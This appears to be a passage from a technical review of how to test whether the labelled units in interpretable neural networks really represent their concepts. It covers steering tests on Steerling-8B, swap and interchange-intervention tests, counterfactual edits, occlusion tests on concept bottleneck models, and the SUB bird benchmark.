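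Since e is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to h however good or bad the concept predictions are. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that the label is accurate. A "sport" unit that tracked the weather would have an equally exact contribution. Madsen and colleagues recognise this and treat the accuracy of the description as a separate condition. Their example is a leaky "sports" unit, which also encodes gender but still has an exact contribution.

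The training encourages the directions to match their labels. It sometimes replaces the model's concept predictions with the annotated ones, much as independent training does in a concept bottleneck model. In a small trial, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens most favoured by each direction fitted the concept's label. The rating reached about 3.7 when half of the predictions were still being replaced late in training, but stalled near 2.6 when the replacement rate fell to zero. This difference did not show up in ordinary language performance, which was the same in both cases.

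### The developer's steering tests

Guide Labs ran the steering tests itself. The tests add the concept's direction d_i, scaled to a chosen strength, to the internal state at every masked position and in every layer from a certain depth onward, rather than setting z_i directly. Later layers transform the result non-linearly, so the exact formula no longer predicts the effect. The tests examine the direction more than the unit, and adding the direction does not always activate the unit. In a late checkpoint from the main training run, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength, and their units stayed near zero.

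For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, then scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and, in a separate call, for quality on the same scale. Madsen and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either score is low. For comparison, they also asked for the concept in the prompt.

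The first steered model's output lost so much quality that prompting for the concept gave a better combined score. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to a failure of validity, because the model had never been trained with an added direction. They then trained it further in short phases, adding a concept's direction at tokens annotated with that concept and rewarding the model for activating the concept's unit and for favouring words typical of the concept.

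| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First model, concept requested in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First model, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Trial of further training without steering practice, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| The same trial with steering practice, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
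| Final base model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the two trials, most of the improvement in the concept score came from the further training alone, while the practice mainly improved quality. The practice added 0.04 to the concept score, which is small enough to be chance with 72 concepts. The final model's combined score is about equal to what prompting achieved on the first model. Madsen and colleagues give no unsteered or prompted scores for the final model, so it is unclear how much steering reduces its quality.

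These averages also don't show how often steering works. An average concept score of 1.25 could mean that 62.5% of the texts scored 2 and the rest 0, so that steering failed more than a third of the time, or that a quarter scored 2 and the rest 1, so that it never failed completely. The harmonic mean of the averages has a similar weakness. If half the texts were fluent but off topic and the other half were on topic but unreadable, both averages and their harmonic mean could be 1, even though no text was usable. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model's score fell from 1.15 to 0.96.

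The results depend on the chosen strength too, so *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests a range of strengths. For each of 100 concepts and each strength, the model continues 30 openings of news texts. A judge scores the fluency of each continuation and how far it has moved towards the concept compared with an unsteered continuation of the same opening. Plotting one score against the other shows how much fluency is lost as the text moves closer to the concept.

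Neither set of scores measures off-target effects other than poor writing. A "formal tone" direction that also shifted every text towards legal topics could still get full marks. Madsen and colleagues found one such effect when they used steering to suppress a concept. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of publishing words, as intended, but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which had negative weights in that direction. They now subtract only the positive weights.

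Another weakness is that the judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, also wrote the tags from which Guide Labs built its concept library, so any quirk in how it interprets a concept could affect both the labels and the scores. In one study, people who saw only the words most typical of a concept rated the library's labels as a better fit than labels written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). This supports the wording of the labels, but the study did not check the judge's scores for steered texts.

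### A test by outside researchers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling-8B five months before the developer's paper appeared. They gave it descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care or faced another hazard, and checked whether its answers identified the hazard. Of the 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, the model identified the hazard in 47 and missed it in 85. They then set the values of 20 units per case by hand, choosing the units whose values differed most between identified and missed hazards of the same kind. They repeated this with 20 units chosen at random.

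| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related units set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard-related units set to the 95th percentile of their values in recognised cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random units set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Hazard-related units did no better than random ones. Switching them off corrected about as many errors as raising them, which is hard to explain if they represent the hazards. The pattern looks more like a general disturbance that changes many answers whichever units are changed.

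Some of the changes may not come from the intervention. The original answers involved random sampling, so regenerating them might have changed some without any change to the units. A control with a different random seed would have measured this. The judge was a list of keywords for urgent situations, which can miss a clear warning that uses other words or count "this is not an emergency" as a warning.

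The test also differs from the developer's. Basu and colleagues chose units by their statistical association with correct answers, and looked for a better medical decision rather than a text about the labelled topic. They describe the library as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues describe one that covers science, technology, philosophy, medicine and law. The result is therefore compatible with a "sport" direction that reliably produces texts about sport, but it suggests that controlling a text's topic may not bring control over the model's judgements.

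### Producing a property is different from using the unit

Even a perfect steering result would not show that the model uses the unit in the same way when nobody intervenes. Suppose that a "sport" unit adds 2 × z to the score of the word "goal". In ordinary texts, z never rises above 0.1, so the unit adds at most 0.2, while the side channel adds 5 whenever the topic is sport. If an experimenter sets z to 5, the unit adds 10 and "goal" appears throughout the text. The unit therefore passes the steering test, even though the model relies almost entirely on the side channel in normal use. Zabounidis and colleagues found a similar gap in their plain side-channel classifier, where true concept values improved the predictions although random ones barely harmed them.

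Training a model to respond to steering widens this gap. Training rewarded Steerling-8B for responding to an added direction, so a good response shows that the training worked. It does not show that the same direction leads the model to write about sport in ordinary text. This matters a great deal to a user who reads the units to find out why the model wrote what it did, though it hardly matters for controlling the output.

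When Steerling-8B successfully suppresses a concept that would otherwise appear, this does not show whether the concept came from its unit or from the side channel. The suppression method also lowers the scores of the concept's typical words directly at the output, so those words would become rarer in either case.

Better evidence would come from prompts that lead the model to write about sport without intervention. The experimenter would remove only the unit's own contribution, leave the side channel and the output scores alone, and check whether the model still writes about sport. The opposite intervention adds sport to a text about something else. The inserted value should be one that the unit takes in ordinary use, and the simplest way to get one is to copy it from another input.

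## Swapping a concept's value between two inputs

A *swap test* copies a unit's value from one input to another. For unit j and inputs a and b, it has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on both inputs to obtain z(a) and z(b).
2. In z(a), replace z_j(a) with z_j(b). Leave the other units alone, and keep r(a) if the model has a side channel.
3. Run the head on the mixture, f(z_1(a), …, z_j(b), …, z_k(a)).
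4. Check whether the output has b's version of property j and a's version of everything else.

In a generator, copying the "red wing" value from a red-winged bird to a brown one should produce the brown bird in the same pose and place, but with a red wing. In the correctly working bird classifier, the same change should move the output from species C or D to A or B, depending on the brown bird's own bill and tail. Resample ablation uses the same operation but measures only how much worse the output becomes, while a swap test compares the output with a specific prediction.

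With copying, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a value using percentiles, and can test units that are long vectors, which nobody could fill in by hand. As in resample ablation, the encoder produced the copied value, but the head may not have received it in combination with a's other units before.

The disadvantage is that the copied value also carries any other information encoded in it. In the leaky classifier, the "red wing" score also encodes the species, so copying the score into a photograph of species C changes the output to A if the score came from a photograph of A, and to B if it came from one of B. The sound classifier gives the same answer in both cases, because both birds have red wings. An experimenter who checked only whether the output became the donor's species would therefore rate the leaky classifier higher. This is why the second half of step 4 matters as much as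 the first.

### Holding one property and randomising the rest

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that uses swapping to test autoencoders of video, audio and other sequences. The models learn without labels, and a separate step after training matches parts of the latent code to properties such as hair colour or movement. These parts are not designed units, but the protocol would work equally well for designed units, whose labels fix the matching in advance.

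For each property, the protocol keeps the part of the code that represents it and randomly replaces the parts for all the other properties. A classifier then predicts the value of every property from the decoded sequence. Ideally, its prediction matches the original value 100% of the time for the kept property and only at chance rate for the others. If all the replacements come from one input, this is the same as an ordinary swap, because keeping input b's hair and taking the rest from input a gives the same code as replacing input a's hair with input b's.

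Accuracy at chance shows that the other properties changed, but not that they took the values of the inserted parts, since a garbled picture could also produce chance accuracy. A stricter test would also compare the output with the donor's properties.

Barami and colleagues summarise the results in one score. Let D be the average accuracy for held properties and E the average distance of the other accuracies from chance. As they describe it, the score is the average of two parts, which can be written as

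score = (D + 1 − E) / 2.

A perfect model scores 1, but a useless one scores far more than 0. In dSprites-Static, one of their datasets, chance accuracy averages 20% across the six properties of simple moving shapes. If the code carried no information about these properties, D would be 0.2 and E would be 0, for a score of 0.6. The score would also be 0.6 if the swap had no effect on the output, because D would be 1 and E would be 0.8.

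The table compares this baseline, calculated here from the number of values each property can take, with the reported scores of the six models.

| Dataset | Useless swap | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites (animated characters) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| dSprites-Static | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| dSprites-Dynamic | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| dMelodies-WAV (short melodies) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

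The best models clearly separate the properties of the animated characters and 3D shapes. On the melodies, even the best score is about what a swap that transfers nothing would get. Two models score exactly 0.60 on dSprites-Static, which suggests that their swaps transfer nothing. Another measure supports this, since the swapped property matched its source only 17% of the time, about chance. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that the score is biased upwards. They suggest rescaling its parts and combining them with a geometric mean, which would bring the score of a useless swap close to zero.

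Scores also fell when GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the outputs, from 0.94 to 0.76 for the best model on Sprites and from 0.93 to 0.74 on 3D Shapes. Barami and colleagues report that using GPT-4o hardly changed the models' ranking when they averaged the swap score with three other measures. The ranking by swap score alone changed more, with one model rising from last place to third on 3D Shapes.

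### Swaps shown only as pictures

Papers also present swaps as rows of pictures, which have the same weakness as latent traversals. Barami and colleagues show one in which a model should have transferred purple hair but produced green hair. They recommend using such pictures to diagnose faults, not as the main evidence. They also show their best model failing on real videos of faces. Swapping the person's sex partly worked, but the result was blurry and the background was still entangled with other properties.

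Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, rely on pictures for their swap results. Their autoencoder, also trained without labels, represents an image as a sum of m pairs:

z = s_1 ⊗ v_1 + … + s_m ⊗ v_m.

Each s_i is a fixed random vector that works like an address, and v_i is the value stored there, chosen from a limited set of learned vectors. The operation ⊗ is circular convolution, which the model can approximately reverse to retrieve the value at an address. The researchers swapped the values at one address between two images, because a set of separate vectors doesn't allow the smooth changes in value used in a traversal.

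They also swapped cumulatively, replacing the first value, then the first two, and so on until the whole code came from the second image. If each address holds one property, each step should change at most one property of the image. They report that their model mostly behaved this way. In one example, two other models produced a light blue wall that appeared in neither original image.

The pictures cover only a few pairs of images, and Velasquez Olivera and colleagues chose the training run that scored best on a related measure. Their strong numerical results come from measures of how units and properties are related, not from swaps. They also cite the pictures to support a proof that the stored values are nearly independent. But the proof concerns the noise that retrieval adds for a given image, so it would hold even if two addresses stored the same property.

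### Comparing a swap with a causal model

If the designer can write down the steps that should lead from input to output, those steps determine the correct output after a swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) uses such a description, called a causal model, as the standard. An *interchange intervention* runs a model on a *base* input but gives chosen variables the values they would have on a *source* input. The experimenter performs the same intervention on the network and on the causal model. If their outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs, the causal model is an *abstraction* of the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of tested pairs for which the outputs match.

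For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and its designer wants one unit to hold the sum of the first two. The causal model is S = x_1 + x_2 and Y = S + x_3. The base input (1, 2, 4) gives S = 3 and Y = 7. The source input (5, 3, 6) gives S = 8 and Y = 14. After the interchange, the causal model combines the source's S with the base's third number, so the right answer is 8 + 4 = 12.

All five networks below add correctly on every ordinary input, so task accuracy cannot distinguish them.

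| What the unit holds and how the head uses it | Value copied from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| S, and the head adds x_3 | 8 | 12 |
| 2S, and the head halves it before adding x_3 | 16 | 12 |
| The full total, which the head passes on | 14 | 14 |
| Only x_1, and the head gets x_2 and x_3 elsewhere | 5 | 11 |
| S, but the head uses an unlabelled copy of it | 8 | 7 |

The last three networks fail, and each wrong answer indicates a different fault. An output of 14 means the unit also carried the third number, 11 means the unit lacked the second number, and 7 means the head bypassed the unit.

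The second network passes the swap test even though its unit holds twice the sum, because copying preserves whatever code the encoder uses. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could read the unit's value or correct it by hand. In this unit an 8 stands for a sum of 4, so a user who set it to 8, intending a sum of 8, would get 4 + 4 = 8 instead of 12.

The accuracy also depends on how the experimenter picks the pairs. If half the birds have red wings, half of all random pairs have the same wing colour. The causal model predicts no change of wing colour for those pairs, so the bypassed classifier gets them all right and reaches about 50% without using the unit. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with different wing colours would show that it gets almost none of them right.

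More complicated causal models may require several swaps at once. The library *pyvene* (2024) can copy values from several sources into the same base, so an experimenter could take S from one input and x_3 from another.

### Models trained on swaps

*Interchange intervention training* uses these swaps to train a network to follow a causal model. The designer assigns parts of the network to variables in the causal model, performs swaps during training, and penalises outputs that differ from the causal model's. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the total loss as the ordinary task loss plus λ times this penalty.

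*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) uses this method to build spelling information into models that read text in chunks of several letters. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to glucose forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that the results can depend on which parts of the network the variables are assigned to. It also states that if the swap loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. But an abstraction has to hold for every pair of base and source inputs, and training covers only a sample of these pairs.

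*SW-VAE* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) trains an autoencoder on swaps without labelling the properties. The two images in each training pair differ in at most k properties. The method treats the k units that differ most between the two codes as representing those properties, and swaps all the other units. The swapped units should represent properties the images share, so the decoded images should stay the same, and the training penalises any change.

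A model could satisfy this penalty with units that carry no information, because swapping them changes nothing. Training therefore also requires the model to reconstruct the images, which forces the code as a whole to carry information.

Zhu and colleagues evaluate the result with other measures and traversals. One measure compares how much information the most informative unit carries about a property with how much the next unit carries. On dSprites images, their model scored 0.42 on this measure, or 0.46 when it was given the exact number of properties that differed in each pair. The best model trained without such pairs scored 0.21. These scores are better evidence than a low swap loss would be, because they did not train the model directly on this measure.

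As with Steerling-8B's steering practice, a good result on pairs like those in training shows mainly that the training worked. A better test would use pairs of a new kind. For example, a model trained on pairs of images that differ in one or two properties could be tested on pairs that differ in all of them.

### Swapping between inputs that share the concept

The rule that SW-VAE uses in training can also test a designed unit. If two birds both have red wings, swapping their "red wing" values should change nothing.

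The *same-label swap* tests the encoder claim that a unit changes only when its concept changes. If the claim holds and inputs a and b have the same value of concept j, then z_j(a) = z_j(b), so swapping these values leaves the output the same whatever the head does. If the output does change, the two values differed for some reason other than the concept, and the head used the difference.

The test requires concept labels to find the pairs, but it doesn't require right answers for the task or a choice of replacement value. For concept embedding models, it makes the improvement suggested earlier by giving the head a "present" vector computed from another red-winged bird. It is also more lenient than requiring a unit to carry no information beyond its concept, since extra information doesn't affect the result if the head doesn't use it.

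In the adding example, the source (2, 1, 6) has the same S as the base (1, 2, 4), so the output should stay at 7, but the network whose unit holds the full total outputs 9. The table shows the same test on the bird classifiers and a swap between different wing colours. In each case, a photograph of species A over water, which the classifier originally labels correctly, receives another bird's "red wing" value.

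| Classifier | Value from B over water | Value from B on a lawn | Value from C on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A | A | C or D |
| Leaky | B | B | C or D |
| Misgrounded | A | C or D | C or D |
| Bypassed | A | A | A |

The same-label swap detects the leaky classifier on any pair of A and B, because the hidden code changes the predicted species. It cannot detect the bypassed classifier, whose output never changes because it does not use the unit. The swap with species C can detect the bypassed classifier, so an experimenter should run both kinds of swap.

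In real models, a changed output can have causes other than leakage. If a branch half hides a red wing, the encoder may reasonably give the wing a lower score, and copying that score could change the prediction. The direction of the change helps distinguish the two explanations. A hidden species code moves the output towards the donor's species, whereas an uncertain score moves it towards brown-winged species regardless of the donor. If the label "red wing" covers both scarlet and crimson, someone also has to decide whether a unit that records the shade still fits the label.

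The misgrounded classifier fails only when the two birds have different backgrounds, so random pairs may miss the fault or show a change without revealing its cause. In the earlier example of 50 red-winged birds, 45 are over water and 5 are on land. The encoder that reads the background gives different scores to about 18% of random pairs, but so does the encoder that reads the wing and makes random mistakes on 5 of the birds.

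Sorting the pairs by whether their backgrounds match distinguishes the two encoders. The background reader scores the two photographs differently in every pair with different backgrounds and in no pair with the same background, while the wing reader does so in about 18% of the pairs in each group. But birds photographed on land may also differ from birds photographed over water in lighting, distance or pose. To show that the background itself is responsible, the experimenter has to change it within a single photograph.

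## Changing the concept in the input

A *counterfactual edit* tests the encoder claim directly, because the experimenter changes what the label names, leaves the rest of the input as it was, and then looks at the unit. The test has four steps:

1. List the properties to edit. The list should cover every unit's concept, and also unlabelled properties that might affect the units, such as the background.
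2. For each input x and each property p, make an edited version x^(p) in which only p differs.
3. Run the encoder on both versions, and record the change in every unit.
4. Average the size of each change over the inputs.

The result is a matrix with one row for each edited property and one column for each unit:

M_pj = average over x of |g_j(x^(p)) − g_j(x)|.

Each unit's column shows its on-target effect in the row for its own concept and its off-target effects in the other rows. Taking absolute values stops a rise on one input from cancelling a fall on another, but it also removes the sign, so the experimenter should check separately that the on-target changes go in the right direction.

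### A worked example

Here is an invented matrix for the misgrounded bird classifier, which computes "red wing" from the water. The classifier's other two units are "long bill" and "forked tail".

| Property edited | "red wing" | "long bill" | "forked tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bill length | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Tail shape | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Background | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

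The bill and tail units behave as their labels imply. The "red wing" unit hardly moves when the wing changes colour, but it moves by 0.92 when the background changes. The same model passed the correction and ablation tests because both overwrite the unit, discarding whatever the encoder computed. Although no unit is named after the background, the background row is needed to show what the "red wing" unit responds to instead of the wing.

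The matrix can also reveal leakage. Suppose the leaky encoder takes its hidden code from the bill, which is long in species A and short in B. Lengthening a red-winged B's bill then raises its "red wing" score from 0.75 to 0.95. Brown-winged birds score 0.05 with either bill, so the average change over all birds is only 0.10. Reporting the two groups separately would show the full 0.20 change in red-winged birds.

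Some large off-target cells are expected. If a model has units for both "red wing" and "brown wing", painting a brown wing red should move both. Before running the test, the experimenter should decide which cells ought to be large. Repainting a red wing in the same red is a useful control, because any movement in that row comes from the editing process.

### Rendered scenes and the effect on the output

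Computer-drawn scenes allow exact edits, because the experimenter can change one setting and draw the scene again. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues drew pictures of a single red or green bar and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They then measured how much the colour affected the networks' output.

Their measure, the *causal concept effect*, is the average change in the output when a concept C is switched on in the input. Writing F(x) for the output of the whole model, encoder and head together, it is

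CaCE = E[F(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[F(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here, do(C = 1) changes the scene rather than a unit. The table compares the effect of this change with the ordinary difference in average output between red bars and green bars.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference between red and green bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
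| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but its output still differs between red and green bars because more of the red bars are horizontal. Comparing each bar with a copy edited to the other colour avoids mistaking this difference for an effect of colour.

These networks had no designed units. In a model that has them, the causal concept effect tests both claims together, because the edit passes through both the encoder and the head. The effect is also an average of signed changes, so it can be zero if a concept raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others.

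A model trained on photographs may respond unpredictably to rendered scenes, so researchers usually train a new model on the rendered scenes, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with their robots. The results then show what a design and training method tend to produce, but not whether the labels in a particular deployed model are right.

### Rewritten reviews

For text, people can make the edits. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and a writer might have to make the food bad or remove any opinion of it. With the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled each text for all four aspects and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

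In one example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter. Changing the praise of the lobster to a complaint lowers the overall rating from four stars to two. In a model with a unit for each aspect, this edit should change the "food" unit but not the "service" unit. Readers' star ratings also provide an external standard for the model's output. If readers lower their rating by two stars, a model that predicts ratings should lower its prediction by about two stars.

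Abraham and colleagues used the collection to evaluate methods that explain ordinary networks, so they did not test designed units. They calculated the effect for each pair of texts, F(x′) − F(x), before averaging, which reveals effects that would cancel out in the average.

A rewrite can change more than its target. Removing an opinion makes a review shorter, and adding a complaint about the food may make the review sound angrier overall. The labels would reveal an accidental change in one of the other three aspects, but not a change in length or tone. Rewriting is also expensive. *MCCE* (2024) reports no other known dataset with human-verified counterfactual texts.

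A substitute that takes less work is to find a second real input that differs mainly in the chosen concept. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) does this alongside the human rewrites, picking reviews whose aspect labels match the desired combination. Close matches are harder to find for images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. It pairs images by minimising the total distance between their internal representations in the network, assuming that images with close representations are alike in their other concepts.

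Matching cannot make up for combinations that are missing from the data. In the earlier set of 100 bird photographs, only 5 of the 50 birds of each kind were outside their usual surroundings. If each red-winged bird is paired with a different brown-winged bird, at most 10 of the 50 pairs can share a background. In at least 40 pairs, the wing and the background change together, which the test needs to avoid.

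### Changing the background

Koh and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, mentioned at the start, in which they pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and another for testing. Concept bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds against the new backgrounds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. The researchers attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts, so that the same concept appears against different backgrounds, but they did not expect the advantage to hold for every set of concepts.

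The concept error of about 7% means about eight wrong values per bird, since there are 112 concepts. The experiment measured accuracy over a whole test set instead of following each bird from one background to another, so it doesn't show which units the background affected. Pasting the same bird onto two scenes would fill in the background row of the matrix. Cut-out birds have drawbacks, such as sharp edges and mismatched lighting, but these would affect both versions.

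### Covering parts of the picture

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether units depend on the right part of an image. They covered the part that a concept describes, then a part belonging to a different concept, and recorded how much the unit's value changed each time. In the bird photographs, they centred a black patch on the body part. They also used everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls, and artificial pictures of triangles and squares.

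| Images and model | Change when its own part is covered | Change when another part is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
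| Everyday scenes, concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Everyday scenes, probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird images, covering the body part a unit was labelled with made little more difference than covering another part, in all three designs. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was no longer visible. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer the tail from the head or body. This agrees with what Saralajew and colleagues found by tracing each score to an image patch.

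A black patch is an imperfect test of this, though, because it removes evidence about the tail without supplying evidence against the predicted colour. A unit might normally use the tail and rely on the head only when the tail is hidden, as a person who knows birds would. To rule this out, the experimenter has to leave the tail visible and give it the wrong colour.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models where possible, partly because their units moved less in another test, which searched for the change outside a concept's region that would move its unit the most. On the shapes, this search moved the standard seven-layer model's units by 1.00 on average, the largest change possible, compared with 0.72 for the concept embedding model and 0.64 for the probabilistic one. In the table, however, covering an unrelated shape moved the standard model's units by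 only 0.05, and those of the other two designs by about a third of the scale. On the photographs, the small off-target effects of those two designs are weak evidence in their favor, because their units barely responded to anything.

The search results are still surprising, because the shapes were independent of each other and gave the models no shortcut. All the models reached perfect accuracy, yet their units moved by at least 0.4 on average, and deeper networks generally did worse. Such a search finds a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes related attacks that add a concept to a model's predictions, or remove one, without changing the predicted class. But a unit that fails under attack may still respond to the right part of ordinary images.

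Raman and colleagues also prove that a unit can be accurate without using its own concept at all. Suppose that s other concepts each provide a clue to concept j. A clue is right with probability at least 1 − α when it is present, and it is present in at least a share β of the images. If the clues occur independently, a predictor that uses only these clues can have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

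The first term covers misleading clues, and the second covers images with no clue. With α = 0.03, β = 0.5 and six clues, the error is below 5%. Training on more varied combinations of concepts makes the clues less reliable. In the experiments, this training also reduced the differences between a unit's scores on images that shared its concept.

### Checking where a prototype looks

A prototype network usually explains a prediction by drawing a box around the part of the image that resembles a training example. The similarity score may also depend on pixels outside the box, although users naturally assume it doesn't. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network compares the prototype with values from a late layer, each of which can depend on a much larger area of the image.

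Their test finds the prototype that responds most strongly to an image and draws its box around the highest 10% of the similarity map. It then searches for changes to the pixels outside the box that lower the prototype's score. Three measures describe the result:

- The *location change* is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of the same size overlap by half, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.
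- The *activation change* is the fraction by which the prototype's highest score falls. In one of their examples it is 75%, although nothing inside the box changed.
- The *rank change* is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.

All three would be zero if the score depended only on the box. Sacha and colleagues report reducing the problem by training the network to give similar scores when it is given only the highlighted region. Like the search by Raman and colleagues, the test is designed to find the most damaging change, so a large value doesn't show that ordinary backgrounds affect the score.

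A good result also doesn't show that a prototype means "red wing". The prototype might respond only to the pixels in the box but use the texture of the feathers instead of their colour. Recolouring the wing inside the box would show which one it uses.

### Editors that change too much

Image generators can edit realistic photographs, but they learn the same correlations as the models under test. Suppose an experimenter asks an editor to give brown-winged birds on land a red wing, and in 40% of the pictures it also adds water. The misgrounded "red wing" unit moves by 0.92 when water appears and by 0.03 otherwise. Its average response to the supposed wing edit is then

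0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.39.

A unit that ignores the wing now appears to respond to it. Sorting the pictures by whether the background changed would expose the mistake.

Goyal and colleagues recognised this danger in their own editor, a type of autoencoder that takes the desired concept as an input. If such an editor is trained on street scenes where cars and bicycles usually occur together, it might add a car when the input specifies a bicycle. They measured the editor's errors on artificial images, where they could calculate the true causal concept effect. In one version of the test, the editor generated both images in a pair, and in the other, it generated only a changed copy of an existing image. The table includes the bars and a set of room photographs with a pasted object.

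| Images, and how often the concept appears in each class | True effect | Both images generated | Original against changed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Generating both images gave estimates close to the truth. Comparing an original with a changed copy usually gave about half the true effect, and almost none of it in the second row, possibly because the copy also contains reconstruction errors that the original lacks. Comparing the changed copy with an unchanged copy from the same editor would put those errors in both images.

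Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks on an editor. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the output, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. Their editor passed both on coloured digits, with effects of 0.152 (out of a maximum of about 0.2) and 0.003. They caution that failing a check suggests a bad estimate, but passing both doesn't prove the estimate is good. For example, an editor that also added water whenever it added a red wing could pass both.

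Recent editors produce better pictures but are not necessarily more precise. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that the results of one text-guided method depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, even when the words were synonyms. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks each edit automatically. Software locates the object that should change, and the edit passes only if it changes enough pixels inside that region and few outside it. This check would catch the added water but miss a new pattern added to the wing along with a new colour, because both changes lie inside the region.

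*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly compares pixels to locate a concept. It strengthens or weakens the concept in a generated image by increasing amounts and looks for regions that change early and keep changing.

### Birds with one substituted feature

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind on birds, contains 38,400 generated images in which a bird has a feature its species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The images cover 33 species and 32 substituted features. They resemble the standard bird photographs, so researchers can test existing models on them without retraining.

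An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random starting point, one of the altered jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two where the generator's predictions were similar and kept them separate elsewhere. They gradually weakened this link so the pictures could diverge, then discarded the second picture.

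They made 500 images for each combination of species and feature, and kept the 50 that another model scored as most likely to show the new feature. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable combinations. In human checks of the finished set, the feature labels were 98.9% accurate.

The table shows how often each model reported the new feature and how often it correctly stopped reporting the old one. The last column is the average of the two, calculated for this report.

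| Model | New feature reported | Old feature not reported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, independent training | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Standard, joint training | 34% | 54% | 44% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Concept embedding | 46% | 87% | 66% |
| Independent, labels for each image | 33% | 74% | 53% |
| Joint, labels for each image | 27% | 67% | 47% |
| People | 94% | 97% | 95% |

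The two standard models were about 96% accurate on the same kinds of features in ordinary test photographs, but here they missed the new feature in most images and still predicted the old one in almost half. This is a serious failure, especially since the filtering favoured images in which the new feature was easy to see.

Bader and colleagues compare each column with a chance level of 50%, but a model that detected nothing would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The average of the two columns is a fairer measure, because it is about 50% for any unit whose output doesn't depend on the picture. Only the concept embedding model's average is clearly better than chance.

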